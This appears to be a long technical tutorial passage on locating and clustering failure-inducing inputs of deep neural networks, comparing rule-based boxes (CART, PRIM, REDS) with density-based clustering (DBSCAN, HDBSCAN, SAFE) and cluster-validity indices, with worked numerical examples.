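*DeepHyperion* describes a method that fixes the boundaries in advance. In the experiments, it divided each of two variables into up to 25 intervals, giving a map of up to 625 small boxes, or cells. The search picks a filled cell at random, slightly alters the input stored there, and finds which cell the new input belongs to. Each cell keeps the input that comes closest to failing, or fails most clearly. The search also counts how many of the inputs generated for each cell failed.

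A cell stands out on the map only if its failure rate is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%. Assuming a 95% interval, eight failures out of eight would be just enough, but seven out of seven would not. Trees usually lack this simple safeguard.

In one hour, starting from handwritten fives, the search generated about 7,300 misread digits using slant and boldness as the two variables. Two existing tools generated 43 and 111. The developers point out that a search guided by decision trees concentrates on regions already known to be dangerous and can leave others untested, whereas their search is meant to fill the whole map.

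For a self-driving car, the map of the number of turns and the sharpness of the tightest turn had no area with a consistently high failure rate. Maps that included the car's average distance from the centre of the lane had such areas. But a car that drives near the edge of its lane is already close to leaving it, so this variable describes how the failure unfolds more than what causes it.

Grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. With 25 intervals per variable, two variables give 625 cells and five give almost ten million, most of which would be empty.

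### Slices defined by combinations of attributes

Many useful variables have only two values, such as rain or no rain. A box then becomes a conjunction of attributes, such as "rain and low light". An algorithm can check every combination instead of choosing one split at a time. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 9,920 conjunctions of up to three conditions. The algorithm can skip many of them because adding a condition never adds images. If only five images show rain and low light, adding a third condition leaves at most five.

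Testing all 9,920 slices makes false alarms likely. Even if no attribute were related to the failures, a test at the usual 5% level would flag about 500 slices. An engineer therefore needs a much stricter test or a second set of images to confirm the slices that stand out. Someone also has to supply the attributes, as with the concepts in CB-SLICE.

### Known faults and their remedies

*Tree-Based Methods* explains that it is infeasible to consider every way of dividing a space into boxes, so CART takes the best split at each step without looking ahead. This doesn't work when two variables matter only in combination. Suppose a network fails when light is below 0.5 and angle is above 0.5, and also when light is above 0.5 and angle is below 0.5. If images are spread evenly over both variables, half of them fail, and half still fail on each side of any split on a single variable. Every possible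 first split therefore has zero gain, so CART never splits at all if it requires a minimum gain.

PRIM's first peel is also a tie, but the algorithm has to remove something. If it removes the brightest tenth, the failure rate falls to 44% in the strip with the smallest angles but stays at 50% in the box as a whole. PRIM therefore peels off that strip next and starts moving towards the dark images with large angles. A search through all pairs of attributes would find both regions directly.

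The leaves of a decision tree can't overlap, so a split that suits one failure region may cut through another. The head-pose failures described earlier filled two vertical and two horizontal strips that crossed each other. A tree can keep both vertical strips whole only by cutting each horizontal strip into three pieces, which gives eight leaves where four boxes would do. If each strip holds about a quarter of the failures, each piece holds about 8%. A minimum error coverage of 20%, like Barlow's, would discard all six pieces, so the engineer would not learn about the head-tilt failures.

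PRIM's boxes can overlap, because once covering has removed the images in the vertical strips, a later box can extend across the gaps they leave. According to Torres Lahoz and colleagues, CART often has better coverage and density than PRIM, but policy analysts have generally found PRIM more useful because CART can need too many regions.

**Instability.** A slightly different set of test images can produce a noticeably different tree. In the light-and-angle example, the first split was clear because its gain was four times that of the best split on angle. If the failure region had been square, the two gains would have been equal, and the order of the questions would have depended on a few images. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, note that CART's boxes vary widely between datasets from the same simulation and may include irrelevant variables. They find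 that PRIM has similar problems when there is little data.

One remedy is bumping, which runs PRIM many times on random resamples of the data, each time with a random subset of the variables. It then discards any box that another box equals or beats on both failure rate and error coverage. Arzamasov and Böhm propose a different remedy, now known as REDS:

1. Simulate a limited number of inputs and record which ones fail.
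2. Train a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees built on different samples of the data, to predict failure from the variables.
3. Draw a large number of new points at random and label them with the forest's predictions.
4. Run PRIM on these new points.

The forest would be too complicated to read, but the final box is as simple as any other. In the example, the 22nd strip had about 11 images. If a forest labelled 100,000 points, the strip would contain about 1,100 of them, and the sampling error would drop from 15 percentage points to 1.5. The forest's mistakes remain, so the method helps only if they are smaller than the sampling error it removes. In tests on simulations of an electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, REDS needed 75% fewer simulation runs on average. None of the tests involved a DNN, but testing a DNN in a slow simulator is much the same problem, and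 the forest can label points without rendering any images.

Torres Lahoz and colleagues choose new simulations more selectively. After each run of PRIM, their method picks the next input to simulate from inside the current box or along its edges, where another result is most likely to change the box's limits.

**Correlated variables.** PRIM can cut only parallel to the axes, so it does poorly when the variables are strongly correlated or when failures lie along a diagonal band. In *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components*, Díaz-Pachón, Dazard and Rao (2014) apply PRIM along the principal components of the data instead of the original variables. They prove that the rotated box captures the peak better for data with a single bell-shaped peak. They advise keeping all the components, since the benefit comes from the rotation. A related method divides the space with a tree and then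 rotates each part separately, which helps when the correlations differ between parts.

Rotation makes the rules harder to read. A limit on "0.7 × light + 0.7 × angle" is still a single limit, but an engineer can't use it to set a lamp or choose photographs as easily as a limit on light alone.

Rules can miss the cause of a failure if it isn't among the available variables. In the junction situation that Kim and colleagues tested, the best rule raised the failure rate only to 44.9%. They suspect this was because the game sometimes added pedestrians near the camera that hadn't been requested, and the network often mistook them for cars. The game kept no record of these pedestrians, so no rule could include them. SEDE, which derives its rules from clusters of failing images, is likewise limited to the variables its simulator can control.

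Choosing variables by hand can also go wrong. To define the features for DeepHyperion's digit maps, three of the researchers rated 630 digits and looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The number of bright pixels matched the boldness ratings well enough, with a correlation of 0.67. In a pilot, the raters agreed on the smoothness of only 66% of the digits, and the best formula for smoothness had a correlation of 0.05. The researchers left smoothness out of the maps, so the maps can't show whether sharp corners in a digit cause errors.

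## Grouping failures by density

Density-based clustering needs only the distance between any two failures and a definition of a dense region. If pictures of sharp-cornered digits lie close together in the feature space, the algorithm can group them without a formula for a property such as smoothness, and a person can notice the corners afterwards.

### DBSCAN step by step

DBSCAN stands for "density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise". It has two settings: a distance, epsilon, and a number of points, MinPts. Attaoui and colleagues describe it in four steps in their 2023 study:

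1. For each point, find all the points within epsilon of it.
2. If there are at least MinPts of them, counting the point itself, mark it as a core point.
3. Link core points that are within epsilon of each other. Each linked set is a cluster. Then add any other point within epsilon of one of its core points, as a border point.
4. Label all remaining points as noise.

Suppose eight failures differ in only one variable, with values 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 5.0. With epsilon at 0.25 and MinPts at 3, DBSCAN classifies them as follows:

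| Failure | Failures within 0.25, itself included | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2 | Border |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | Core |
| 1.4 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | Core |
| 1.6 | 1.4, 1.6 | Border |
| 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | Core |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | Noise |

This gives one noise point and two clusters, one from 1.0 to 1.6 and the other from 3.0 to 3.2. Nobody had to choose the number of clusters in advance.

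The failures at 1.0 and 1.6 are 0.6 apart, more than twice epsilon, but they share a cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them. Chaining lets a cluster follow a curve or a ring, but it can also join failures with different causes. Six more failures at 1.8, 2.0 and so on up to 2.8 would merge everything from 1.0 to 3.2 into one cluster. The crossing strips of head-pose failures could merge in the same way.

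Small changes to the settings can completely change the result. With MinPts at 4 and the same epsilon, no failure has enough neighbours to be a core point, so all eight become noise. With MinPts back at 3 and epsilon raised to 1.5, the gap of 1.4 between the two clusters is less than epsilon, so they merge into one cluster of seven. The failure at 5.0 remains noise because its nearest neighbour is 1.8 away.

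The order in which DBSCAN visits points affects only border points within reach of two clusters, a case Attaoui and colleagues consider unlikely. The definition of MinPts matters more. *DISCO* (Beer, Krieger et al., 2025) requires a core point to have *more* than MinPts neighbours. Under that rule, a MinPts of 3 and an epsilon of 0.25 would turn all eight failures into noise. Anyone copying a setting from a paper should therefore check how their software applies MinPts.

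### HDBSCAN and clusters of different densities

A single epsilon can't suit every group if some are much more crowded than others. Suppose two tight groups of failures lie 0.5 apart, and the members of a third, looser group are 0.6 apart. Linking the loose group requires an epsilon of at least 0.6, which also merges the tight ones. Any epsilon below 0.5 keeps the tight groups separate but turns the loose one into noise. DNN failures may often look like this, since common causes tend to produce crowded groups and rare causes sparse ones.

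HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version of DBSCAN, considers every value of epsilon. It first finds each point's core distance, the smallest epsilon at which the point becomes a core point. It then computes the mutual reachability distance between each pair of points, which is the largest of their two core distances and the distance between them. This is the smallest epsilon at which both are core points and DBSCAN would link them.

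For the eight failures, again with MinPts at 3, we can start with a very large epsilon and lower it:

- Down to 1.9, all eight failures are together. Below that, the one at 5.0 drops out.
- Below 1.4, the other seven split into the group of four and the group of three.
- Below 0.4, the failures at 1.0 and 1.6 are no longer core points and drop out. This leaves two failures, fewer than a minimum cluster size of 3, so the group of four disappears.
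- The group of three lasts until epsilon falls below 0.2.

HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that persist longest as epsilon falls. The usual score takes 1/epsilon when each member leaves the cluster, subtracts 1/epsilon when the cluster appeared, and adds up the differences. The group of four scores 4 × (1/0.4 − 1/1.4), or 7.1, and the group of three scores 3 × (1/0.2 − 1/1.4), or 12.9. The cluster containing everything scores 7/1.4 + 1/1.9, or 5.5. The two smaller groups score more in total, so HDBSCAN selects them, giving the same result as DBSCAN with an epsilon of 0.25.

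HDBSCAN finds all three groups because it can select the two tight ones at a small epsilon and the loose one at a larger epsilon. The user still has to choose a minimum cluster size. A higher minimum excludes small groups, leaving fewer clusters, which are less likely to be accidental.

### SAFE on the head-pose failures

SAFE applies DBSCAN to the 1,580 pictures that the head-pose network got wrong. It first shrinks each picture to the 224 by 224 pixels that VGG-16 requires, then uses VGG-16 to turn it into 512 numbers. PCA reduces these to 256. DBSCAN then groups the pictures into 20 clusters, with epsilon set to 0.9 and MinPts to 9. SAFE saves each cluster as a folder and an animated image, and the engineer looks through a few pictures from each.

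Two inconsistent figures in the published accounts could confuse anyone trying to repeat this. In their worked example, Attaoui and colleagues give the head-pose network's accuracy as 88.03%, but their table of networks gives 44.07%. The table is right, because 1,580 failures among 2,825 test pictures leave 44.07% correct. The 88.03% belongs to another network, which detects whether eyes are open or closed. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) also report in *SAFE*, a short paper about the software, that PCA reduces 4,096 features to 256 instead of 512. VGG-16 can supply either number, depending on the layer.

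The researchers chose 256 after trying every power of two from 2 to 256 on all their networks. The best value was also the largest they tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

They also trained the head-pose network ten times, with a different split of the data each time. SAFE found between 20 and 30 clusters depending on the run, so the exact number isn't very meaningful. In the median run, only 22% of the failures were core points, and the rest were border points or noise. For the network that detects closed eyes, the median was 90%.

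Attaoui and colleagues take a high share of core points as a sign of complicated, non-convex clusters. This seems doubtful, because a dense round cluster can also consist almost entirely of core points. In the example with eight failures, the second cluster is a plain interval, yet all three of its members are core points. The share depends at least as much on epsilon and MinPts as on the clusters' shape.

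### How SAFE chooses its settings

To choose epsilon, SAFE measures the distance from each failure to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. When plotted, the distances typically form a curve that stays low for most failures and then rises steeply for the isolated ones. SAFE sets epsilon at the bend, or elbow. The 2023 study finds the bend automatically by drawing a straight line from the first point of the curve to the last and taking the point on the curve farthest from that line.

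For the eight failures, the sorted distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8. The curve is farthest from the line at the last 0.2, just before the jump to 1.8. An epsilon of 0.2 gives the same two clusters and one noise point as before.

An epsilon chosen from nearest-neighbour distances may be too small, because these distances show only how close one neighbour is, while a core point needs eight neighbours when MinPts is 9. This could be why so few head-pose failures were core points. The problem is worse if the test set contains many pairs of almost identical pictures, because most nearest-neighbour distances are then close to zero and the elbow is a poor guide to the spacing of the groups. A common alternative is to plot the distance to a farther neighbour, chosen to match MinPts.

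With epsilon fixed, SAFE runs DBSCAN for several values of MinPts and keeps the result with the highest silhouette index. For each failure, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the index is the average over all failures. The failure at 1.0 is on average 0.4 from the rest of its cluster and 2.1 from the other cluster, so it scores (2.1 − 0.4)/2.1, or 0.81.

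### Why the silhouette can reject the right clusters

The silhouette uses average distances, so it works well for compact, roughly convex clusters. But DBSCAN's main attraction is that it can find clusters of other shapes, and the silhouette is misleading for some of these.

Suppose a network fails when a lamp is 2.5 metres from the driver in any direction and, for a different reason, when the lamp is right next to the driver. On a floor plan, the failures form a ring around a small clump. The average distance between two points on a circle of radius r is 4r/π, or about 1.27r. Each failure on the ring is therefore about 1.27r from the other ring failures, on average, but only r from the clump. Its silhouette is (1 − 1.27)/1.27, or −0.21, even though the ring and the clump are separate and each has a single cause. A negative silhouette normally suggests that a point is in the wrong cluster.

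Beer and colleagues found the same problem on artificial data with known clusters. They compared the correct clusters with those from k-means, which cuts across the shapes. They scored each clustering with the silhouette and with density-based clustering validation (DBCV), a 2014 index designed for clusters of any shape. Both indices run from −1 to 1.

| Data and clusters | Silhouette | DBCV |
|---|---|---|
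| Three spirals, correct clusters | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Three spirals, k-means | 0.36 | −0.96 |
| Nine clusters of various shapes, correct clusters | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Nine clusters of various shapes, k-means | 0.40 | −0.84 |

The silhouette was higher for the wrong clusters both times. This does less harm in SAFE, which uses the silhouette only to choose among DBSCAN results with the same epsilon, not to choose between DBSCAN and k-means. But SAFE can still end up with a MinPts that is too high. If the ring has a few thin stretches, a higher MinPts breaks it into separate arcs at those points. The arcs are more compact than the ring, so the silhouette may rise, and the engineer then gets several clusters for one cause.

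The silhouette also has no natural way to handle noise. If the software leaves noise out of the average, a high MinPts can improve the score by discarding failures that don't fit well in any cluster. If it treats all the noise as one cluster, the score falls even when every noise point is isolated. On four well-separated clusters, Beer and colleagues saw the silhouette drop from 0.95 to 0.30 when they added scattered points and correctly labelled them as noise.

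### DBCV as an alternative

DBCV asks whether the weakest link inside a cluster is shorter than the gap to the next cluster. Chicco, Sabino and colleagues (2025), in *The DBCV index is more informative than DCSI, CDbw, and VIASCKDE indices*, set out the calculation:

1. For each point in a cluster of n points, take the distances d₁, d₂ and so on to the other members, and compute a core distance of [(1/(n − 1)) · Σ(1/dⱼ)^D]^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions. This is a kind of average that gives most weight to the closest members.
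2. Define the length of a link between two points as the largest of their two core distances and the actual distance between them.
3. Connect all the points in the cluster by the tree with the smallest total length. The longest link inside the tree, leaving out those to its end points, is the cluster's sparseness, S.
4. Find the shortest link from the cluster to any other cluster. This is its separation, P.
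5. Score the cluster as (P − S)/max(P, S), then average over the clusters, weighting each by its share of all the points.

For the failures from 1.0 to 1.6, S is 0.24 and P is 1.4, so the cluster scores 0.83. The ring around the clump also scores well. If it consists of 100 evenly spaced failures, S is about 0.34r and P is r, so it scores 0.66, compared with −0.21 under the silhouette.

Chicco and colleagues tested DBCV on artificial crescents, circles and tulip shapes, which they made harder to separate in nine steps per shape. A good index should fall as the clusters become less distinct. DBCV fell in 26 of the 36 steps, compared with 20, 16 and 14 for three other density-based indices. Beer and colleagues used artificial data with ten clusters in 100 dimensions to check whether an index could help choose epsilon. Of the indices they compared, only DBCV and their own index, DISCO, were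 highest at the epsilon that gave ten clusters.

DBCV has weaknesses of its own. Noise points count towards the total in step 5 but add nothing to the score, so one noise point among eight failures limits the score to 0.875 however good the clusters are. In the test with four clusters, the extra points lowered DBCV from 1.00 to 0.50 both when they were truly isolated and when they lay inside the clusters and should have belonged to them. Reordering the data can also change the score, because there may be several equally short trees. In a test with two crescents, putting 2 of the 50 points in each crescent into the wrong cluster lowered the score to −1.

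The power D in step 1 gives the nearest neighbour more weight as the number of dimensions, D, grows. In SAFE's 256 dimensions, the core distance of a failure in a cluster of 80 would be at most 2% more than the distance to its nearest neighbour, so a failure with one near-duplicate would appear to be in a crowded area even if nothing else were nearby. DBCV is probably more informative after a reduction to a few dimensions.

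DBCV is also not always better than the silhouette on real data. Beer and colleagues clustered each dataset in about ten ways and checked how well each index tracked agreement with the known classes. On digits written with a digital pen, the correlation was 0.75 for the silhouette and −0.01 for DBCV, possibly because the classes were compact. An engineer who doesn't know the clusters' shapes in advance could compute both indices and look at pictures from the clusters when the two disagree.

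DISCO keeps the silhouette's formula but changes the distance. It finds the path through the data between two points whose longest step is as short as possible, and uses the length of that step as the distance. Two points on opposite sides of a ring therefore count as close. DISCO also scores each noise point by how isolated it is. In the test with four clusters, it gave 0.98 for correct noise labels and 0.23 for incorrect ones. *Central Description Length (CDL) Clustering Validation Index* (2026) proposes another index, which picked the right number of clusters on every artificial dataset of irregular shapes in its tests. All these indices measure only the geometry of the clusters, so a high score doesn't show that each cluster has a single cause.

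### Estimating the number of faults with HDBSCAN

Software testers like to count distinct faults, because repeated failures from the same fault add little information. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues therefore count each cluster of failures as one fault in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*. They collected failures from the training and test sets and described each by 512 VGG-16 features, the correct class and the predicted class. They then applied UMAP and HDBSCAN, choosing the settings by silhouette and DBCV scores and by inspecting the clusters by hand.

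| Dataset and network | Failures (training + test) | Clusters | Test failures left as noise | Silhouette | DBCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), LeNet-5 | 8,055 + 1,215 | 85 | 58 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), LeNet-1 | 9,754 + 1,542 | 137 | 72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), LeNet-4 | 5,636 + 1,157 | 141 | 101 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 12-layer network | 1,173 + 1,707 | 187 | 56 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
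| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet20 | 2,191 + 1,384 | 177 | 78 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| House numbers (SVHN), LeNet-5 | 151 + 3,009 | 147 | 213 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

HDBSCAN labelled only 3% to 9% of the test failures as noise. This may be partly because UMAP pulls isolated points towards their nearest neighbours. UMAP also tends to raise the silhouette score. The researchers excluded the noise points from their later experiments and treated the number of clusters as a lower bound on the number of faults.

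That minimum is less reliable than it sounds, because one fault can produce several clusters. The number of clusters also has little to do with the number of failures. LeNet-5 had 9,270 failures on digits and 85 clusters, about 109 failures per cluster, while the 12-layer network had 2,880 failures on photographs and 187 clusters, about 15 per cluster. The failures on photographs may have more causes, but different clustering settings could also explain the higher number of clusters.

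Recording each class as a single number is also questionable, because it places a seven next to an eight and far from a one, although sevens and ones are easier to confuse.

To test whether the clusters corresponded to faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the ten largest clusters for each of the two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on the original training set plus 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the other 15%. They repeated this five times with different random splits. On average, the retrained 12-layer network correctly classified 67% of the held-out failures, compared with 28% of the failures in other clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%.

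The difference shows that failures in the same cluster have something in common that retraining can address. But some of the improvement in other clusters may have come from retraining itself, because a retrained network makes somewhat different mistakes even without new data. Two clusters could also share a fault, so that retraining on one fixes much of the other, and an average over more than a hundred clusters would hide this. Because the held-out failures resemble the added ones, the network could improve on them even if the cluster as a whole has no single cause.

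### Signs that the clustering has gone wrong

If epsilon is too large, nearly all the failures end up in one cluster. SAFE came close to this with a network that detects whether a person is wearing glasses. In each of ten training runs, the network had between 758 and 933 failures, which SAFE sorted into two clusters. The silhouette can't be computed for fewer than two groups, so this is close to the lowest number SAFE could have returned. The network has only two possible answers, and the clusters may only separate missed glasses from false alarms.

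Chaining can also produce a giant cluster, even when epsilon is reasonable. Lowering epsilon slightly helps to check for this. If the cluster splits into a few large pieces, a thin bridge of failures probably connected them, and the engineer can look at the pictures on that bridge. If the cluster only loses members around its edges, the failures may form one continuous group.

If epsilon is too small or MinPts too high, few failures become core points, and DBSCAN labels most failures as noise. This happens easily in high-dimensional data, where most distances are similar. Reducing the dimensions first usually helps, as does HDBSCAN, although HDBSCAN still left out more than half of the dog photographs. An engineer should always check how many failures the clusters contain, because even twenty clear clusters explain little if they hold only a tenth of the failures.

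Density-based clustering can miss rare causes of failure, which is the hardest problem to notice because the remaining clusters can look excellent. Attaoui and colleagues write that ten pictures with the eye in an unusual position would form a cluster if MinPts is 10 or less and become noise if it is higher, though they consider a higher value unlikely.

A group of MinPts or more pictures forms a cluster only if at least one of them has MinPts pictures within epsilon, counting itself. In the earlier example, the four failures from 1.0 to 1.6 all became noise with MinPts at 4, because none of them had the other three within epsilon. SAFE sets MinPts to 9 for head poses, so a cause behind 0.5% of the 1,580 failures, or about eight pictures, could not form a cluster on its own.

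The simplest precaution is to look through the noise as well as the clusters. If there is too much noise to look through, the engineer can run DBSCAN again on the noise alone, with a larger epsilon or a lower MinPts. An engineer with a simulator can also generate more test pictures; twice as many would give each rare failure about twice as many neighbours within the same distance.

### Grouping driving failures with a graph

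Some researchers avoid clustering methods that label points as noise. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) tested two neural-network driving controllers on a simulated highway, where a second car learned to provoke collisions. They kept only crashes that the controller could have avoided because the second car had left a safe distance, which gave about 200 distinct failures per controller. They rejected DBSCAN and HDBSCAN because these can be very sensitive to their settings and often leave many outliers to inspect by hand.

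Their method describes each crash as a sequence of events, with one code per time step. A typical sequence might be a few uneventful steps, the other car cutting in, two more uneventful steps, the other car braking, and the collision. The distance d between two crashes is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements of codes needed to turn one sequence into the other. The method links each crash to its k most similar ones, with strength 1/(1 + d). The Leiden algorithm then divides the resulting graph into groups with many strong links inside them and few between them. Like density-based methods, Leiden looks for connected groups, but it has no density threshold and places every crash in a group.

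Clustering reduced the 200 failures to about 12 patterns per controller. In some, the controller changed lanes without enough room, and in others it failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. One pattern, in which the controller moved to avoid the other car and then changed lanes into it, occurred with only one of the controllers. These clusters are easier to describe than groups of VGG-16 features because their coordinates are named events.

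Counting edits step by step can give a short delay more weight than a difference in what the cars did. Two crashes with the same events are three edits apart if one has three more uneventful steps, but replacing a cut-in with a different manoeuvre takes only one edit.

The researchers chose k using about 100 scenarios they had already sorted into seven groups, and engineers facing unfamiliar failures may not have such a reference set. Their method also places every crash in a group, so an unusual one ends up among crashes it barely resembles. DBSCAN would have labeled it as noise, and an engineer might then have noticed it.

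## Where the two approaches give different answers

In the light-and-angle example, the network failed on every dark image with a large head angle and on nothing else. A single box picks out those 100 images, and so would DBSCAN with suitable settings. The two approaches give different answers when the failures form some other shape, or when the test set contains far more of some kinds of input than others.

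### A diagonal band of failures

Suppose x is the direction a driver's face points and y is the direction of a lamp, both scaled from 0 to 1. The network fails whenever the lamp shines almost straight into the face, meaning that x and y differ by at most 0.1. If the test inputs cover the unit square evenly, the failures fill a band along its diagonal. The inputs it handles correctly fill two right triangles with legs of 0.9 and a combined area of 0.81, so the network fails on 19% of inputs.

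A single box around all the failures is the whole square, so it doesn't show where in the square they are. An engineer could place equal squares corner to corner along the diagonal. A square with side s contains a failure area of s² − (s − 0.1)², if s is at least 0.1. With two squares, s is 0.5 and each has a failure area of 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, which is 36% of the square. Together they contain 0.18 of the total failure area of 0.19. The engineer could also cut the space into vertical columns of equal width and draw the shortest box in each column that contains all its failures.

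| Boxes | Failure rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One box around everything | 19% | 100% |
| Two squares | 36% | 94.7% |
| Five squares | 75% | 78.9% |
| Ten squares | 100% | 52.6% |
| Ten columns | 67.9% | 100% |
| Ninety columns | 95% | 100% |

The ten squares contain no correct inputs, but they miss nearly half of the failures, which lie in small triangles between neighbouring squares. No box free of correct inputs can be larger than one of these squares, and each square holds about 5% of the failures. A square needs sides of 0.24 to reach Barlow's minimum error coverage of 20%, and about a third of the inputs in a square that size are correct.

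With enough boxes, an engineer can approximate a diagonal region, or any other region with an ordinary boundary, as closely as they like, but a closer fit takes more boxes. In the column version, halving the area of wrongly included inputs takes twice as many boxes, and if the border slanted across three variables it would take about four times as many. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) repeats the advice to use no more than three or four regions, each with limits on two or three variables. Five squares already exceed that, and it would be hard to see from a list of ninety columns that the lamp was shining into the driver's face.

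An algorithm may also fail to find boxes that exist. In the band example, every vertical or horizontal slice has a failure rate of 20%, except near the edges of the square. The best first split for CART therefore has a gain of about 0.0005, compared with 0.080 in the light-and-angle example. A minimum-gain requirement could stop the tree before its first split, as with variables that matter only in combination.

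A density-based cluster can follow the whole band if the test set is large enough. With 1,000 test inputs there are about 190 failures, and a failure in the middle of the band has on average 15 others within a distance of 0.07. With MinPts at 4, DBSCAN would almost certainly link them all. With 100 test inputs the average drops to 1.5, so most of the 19 failures would not be core points.

Irrelevant variables make the failures sparser in the same way. If the engineer also records the colour of the lamp, which has no effect on the network, the 1,000 inputs are spread over a cube instead of a square, and the average number of neighbours within 0.07 falls from 15 to 1.4. A tree or PRIM can leave such a variable unrestricted, but DBSCAN's distances include every variable. Ter Horst and colleagues test rule methods with up to 30 dimensions to see whether an algorithm can still pick out the few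 variables that matter.

One interval on the new variable x − y, from −0.1 to 0.1, describes the failures much more briefly than ninety boxes or a list of 190 images. Its failure rate and error coverage are both 100%. It is also easy to interpret, because x − y is the angle between the face and the lamp.

An engineer who doesn't think of the variable x − y could look for it with principal components, which Díaz-Pachón and colleagues compute before applying PRIM. The components need to be computed from the failures alone. The failures spread about ten times as far along the band as across it, so their second component is x − y up to a scale factor. The full test set is spread evenly over a square and varies equally in every direction, so its components would have no preferred direction.

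A decision tree can also make slanted splits. For each class, the HHCART(D) algorithm finds the direction in which the class varies most, reflects the data so that this direction lines up with an axis, and makes an ordinary split on the reflected data. Ter Horst and colleagues compared it with PRIM and CART on artificial shapes designed to be hard for boxes, and found that it did not outperform them. Like rotated boxes, slanted splits tend to give rules that are harder to read.

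### Why the borders of failure regions slant

In ordinary software, failure regions are often boxes. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) describes three common patterns of failing inputs, with a short faulty program for each. The first program fails in a square block, where X and Y are both between 0 and 10. The second has "Y ≤ 0" instead of "Y ≤ 1", so it fails along a strip where Y is 1. Both regions are boxes because the conditions in the code test one variable at a time. The third fails at isolated points, where X and Y are both multiples of 4. The researchers who named these patterns thought that blocks and strips were more common than isolated points.

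A neural network isn't limited to conditions on a single input. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow* (Villani and Schoots, 2023) uses the fact that such a network divides its input space into flat-sided pieces and computes a linear function on each. Every side comes from a condition of the form h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … > c. In the paper's two-variable example, one dividing line is the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0.

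Within each piece, the border between two classes is flat, because it lies where two linear scores are equal. It runs parallel to the axes only if the two scores have equal weights for every input but one. Errors occur where the network's border and the true one differ, so failure regions probably have slanted sides too. This applies when the border is plotted against the network's inputs, such as pixel values, but the same border can be curved when plotted against head angle and light.

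The true border can also slant. The gaze network that Fahmy and colleagues tested classifies gaze into eight directions, with limits between classes at 22.5°, 67.5° and every 45° after that. Some of its failures cluster close to these limits. If an engineer plots the pupil's sideways movement against its vertical movement, all eight limits are slanted lines from the centre, and boxes fit the failures badly. If the engineer plots the failures by gaze angle instead, those near each limit fill a short interval. The simulator recorded the gaze angle, so the better variable was already available.

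### Non-rectangular and non-convex regions

The diagonal band, where x and y differ by at most 0.1, is convex, although people sometimes have this kind of region in mind when they call failures "non-convex". If two points are in the band, so is every point on the segment between them. Within the unit square, the band is a hexagon with two long sides. Boxes describe it badly because those sides slant.

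If a failure region is convex, every input between two failing inputs in it also fails. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) assumes convexity in a method for mapping a failure region from a single failing input. The method moves from that input in steps of a fixed length in a chosen direction until the program gives a correct answer. It then reverses direction and halves the step length, and does so again each time it crosses the region's border. This finds a failing input very close to the border, from which the search can continue in other directions.

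Joining these inputs gives an approximate region. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a circular failure region, using four failing inputs and then six. A square with its corners on the circle covers 64% of the disc, and a regular hexagon covers 83%. Six failing inputs at the corners of the band would recover it exactly.

A ring of lamp positions around the driver, like those described earlier, is non-convex. Suppose the network fails when the lamp is between 0.6 and 1 metre from the driver. Two failures on opposite sides of the driver have correct inputs between them, so joining failing inputs would include those correct inputs too.

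The ring has an area of π(1² − 0.6²), or about 2.01, and the smallest box around it has an area of 4, so the failure rate of that box is about 50%. The smallest convex region that contains every failure is the full disc, which raises the failure rate only to 64%. Four boxes arranged like a picture frame around a square hole reach 61%. Rotating the axes doesn't help, since a ring looks the same from every direction.

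With enough failures, DBSCAN can group the ring into a single cluster, but a single range of distances from the driver describes it just as well. A flexible cluster is needed only where nobody has found a good variable like this distance, as is common with photographs.

### Which shapes hierarchical clustering can follow

Attaoui and colleagues cited cluster shape as a reason for using DBSCAN in SAFE. HUDD uses hierarchical clustering, which they say "only finds spherical clusters". That claim is too broad, because the shapes hierarchical clustering finds depend on how the algorithm is configured.

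Hierarchical clustering, in its usual form, starts with every failure in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The user has to choose a linkage, the rule that defines how close two clusters are:

- **Single linkage** takes the distance between their two nearest members.
- **Complete linkage** takes the distance between their two farthest members.
- **Average linkage** takes the average distance over all pairs with one member from each cluster.
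- **Ward linkage** takes the amount by which a merger would increase the total squared distance from members to the centre of their cluster.

Suppose two causes each produce eight failures in a straight row, one unit apart, and the rows run side by side three units apart. The algorithm has reached four clusters, each containing half a row. The left half of the upper row can merge with the right half of the same row or with the left half of the lower row:

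| Linkage | Other half of the same row | Opposite half of the other row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 3 | Each row is a cluster |
| Complete | 7 | 4.2 | Each cluster mixes both rows |
| Average | 4 | 3.4 | Each cluster mixes both rows |
| Ward | 32 | 18 | Each cluster mixes both rows |

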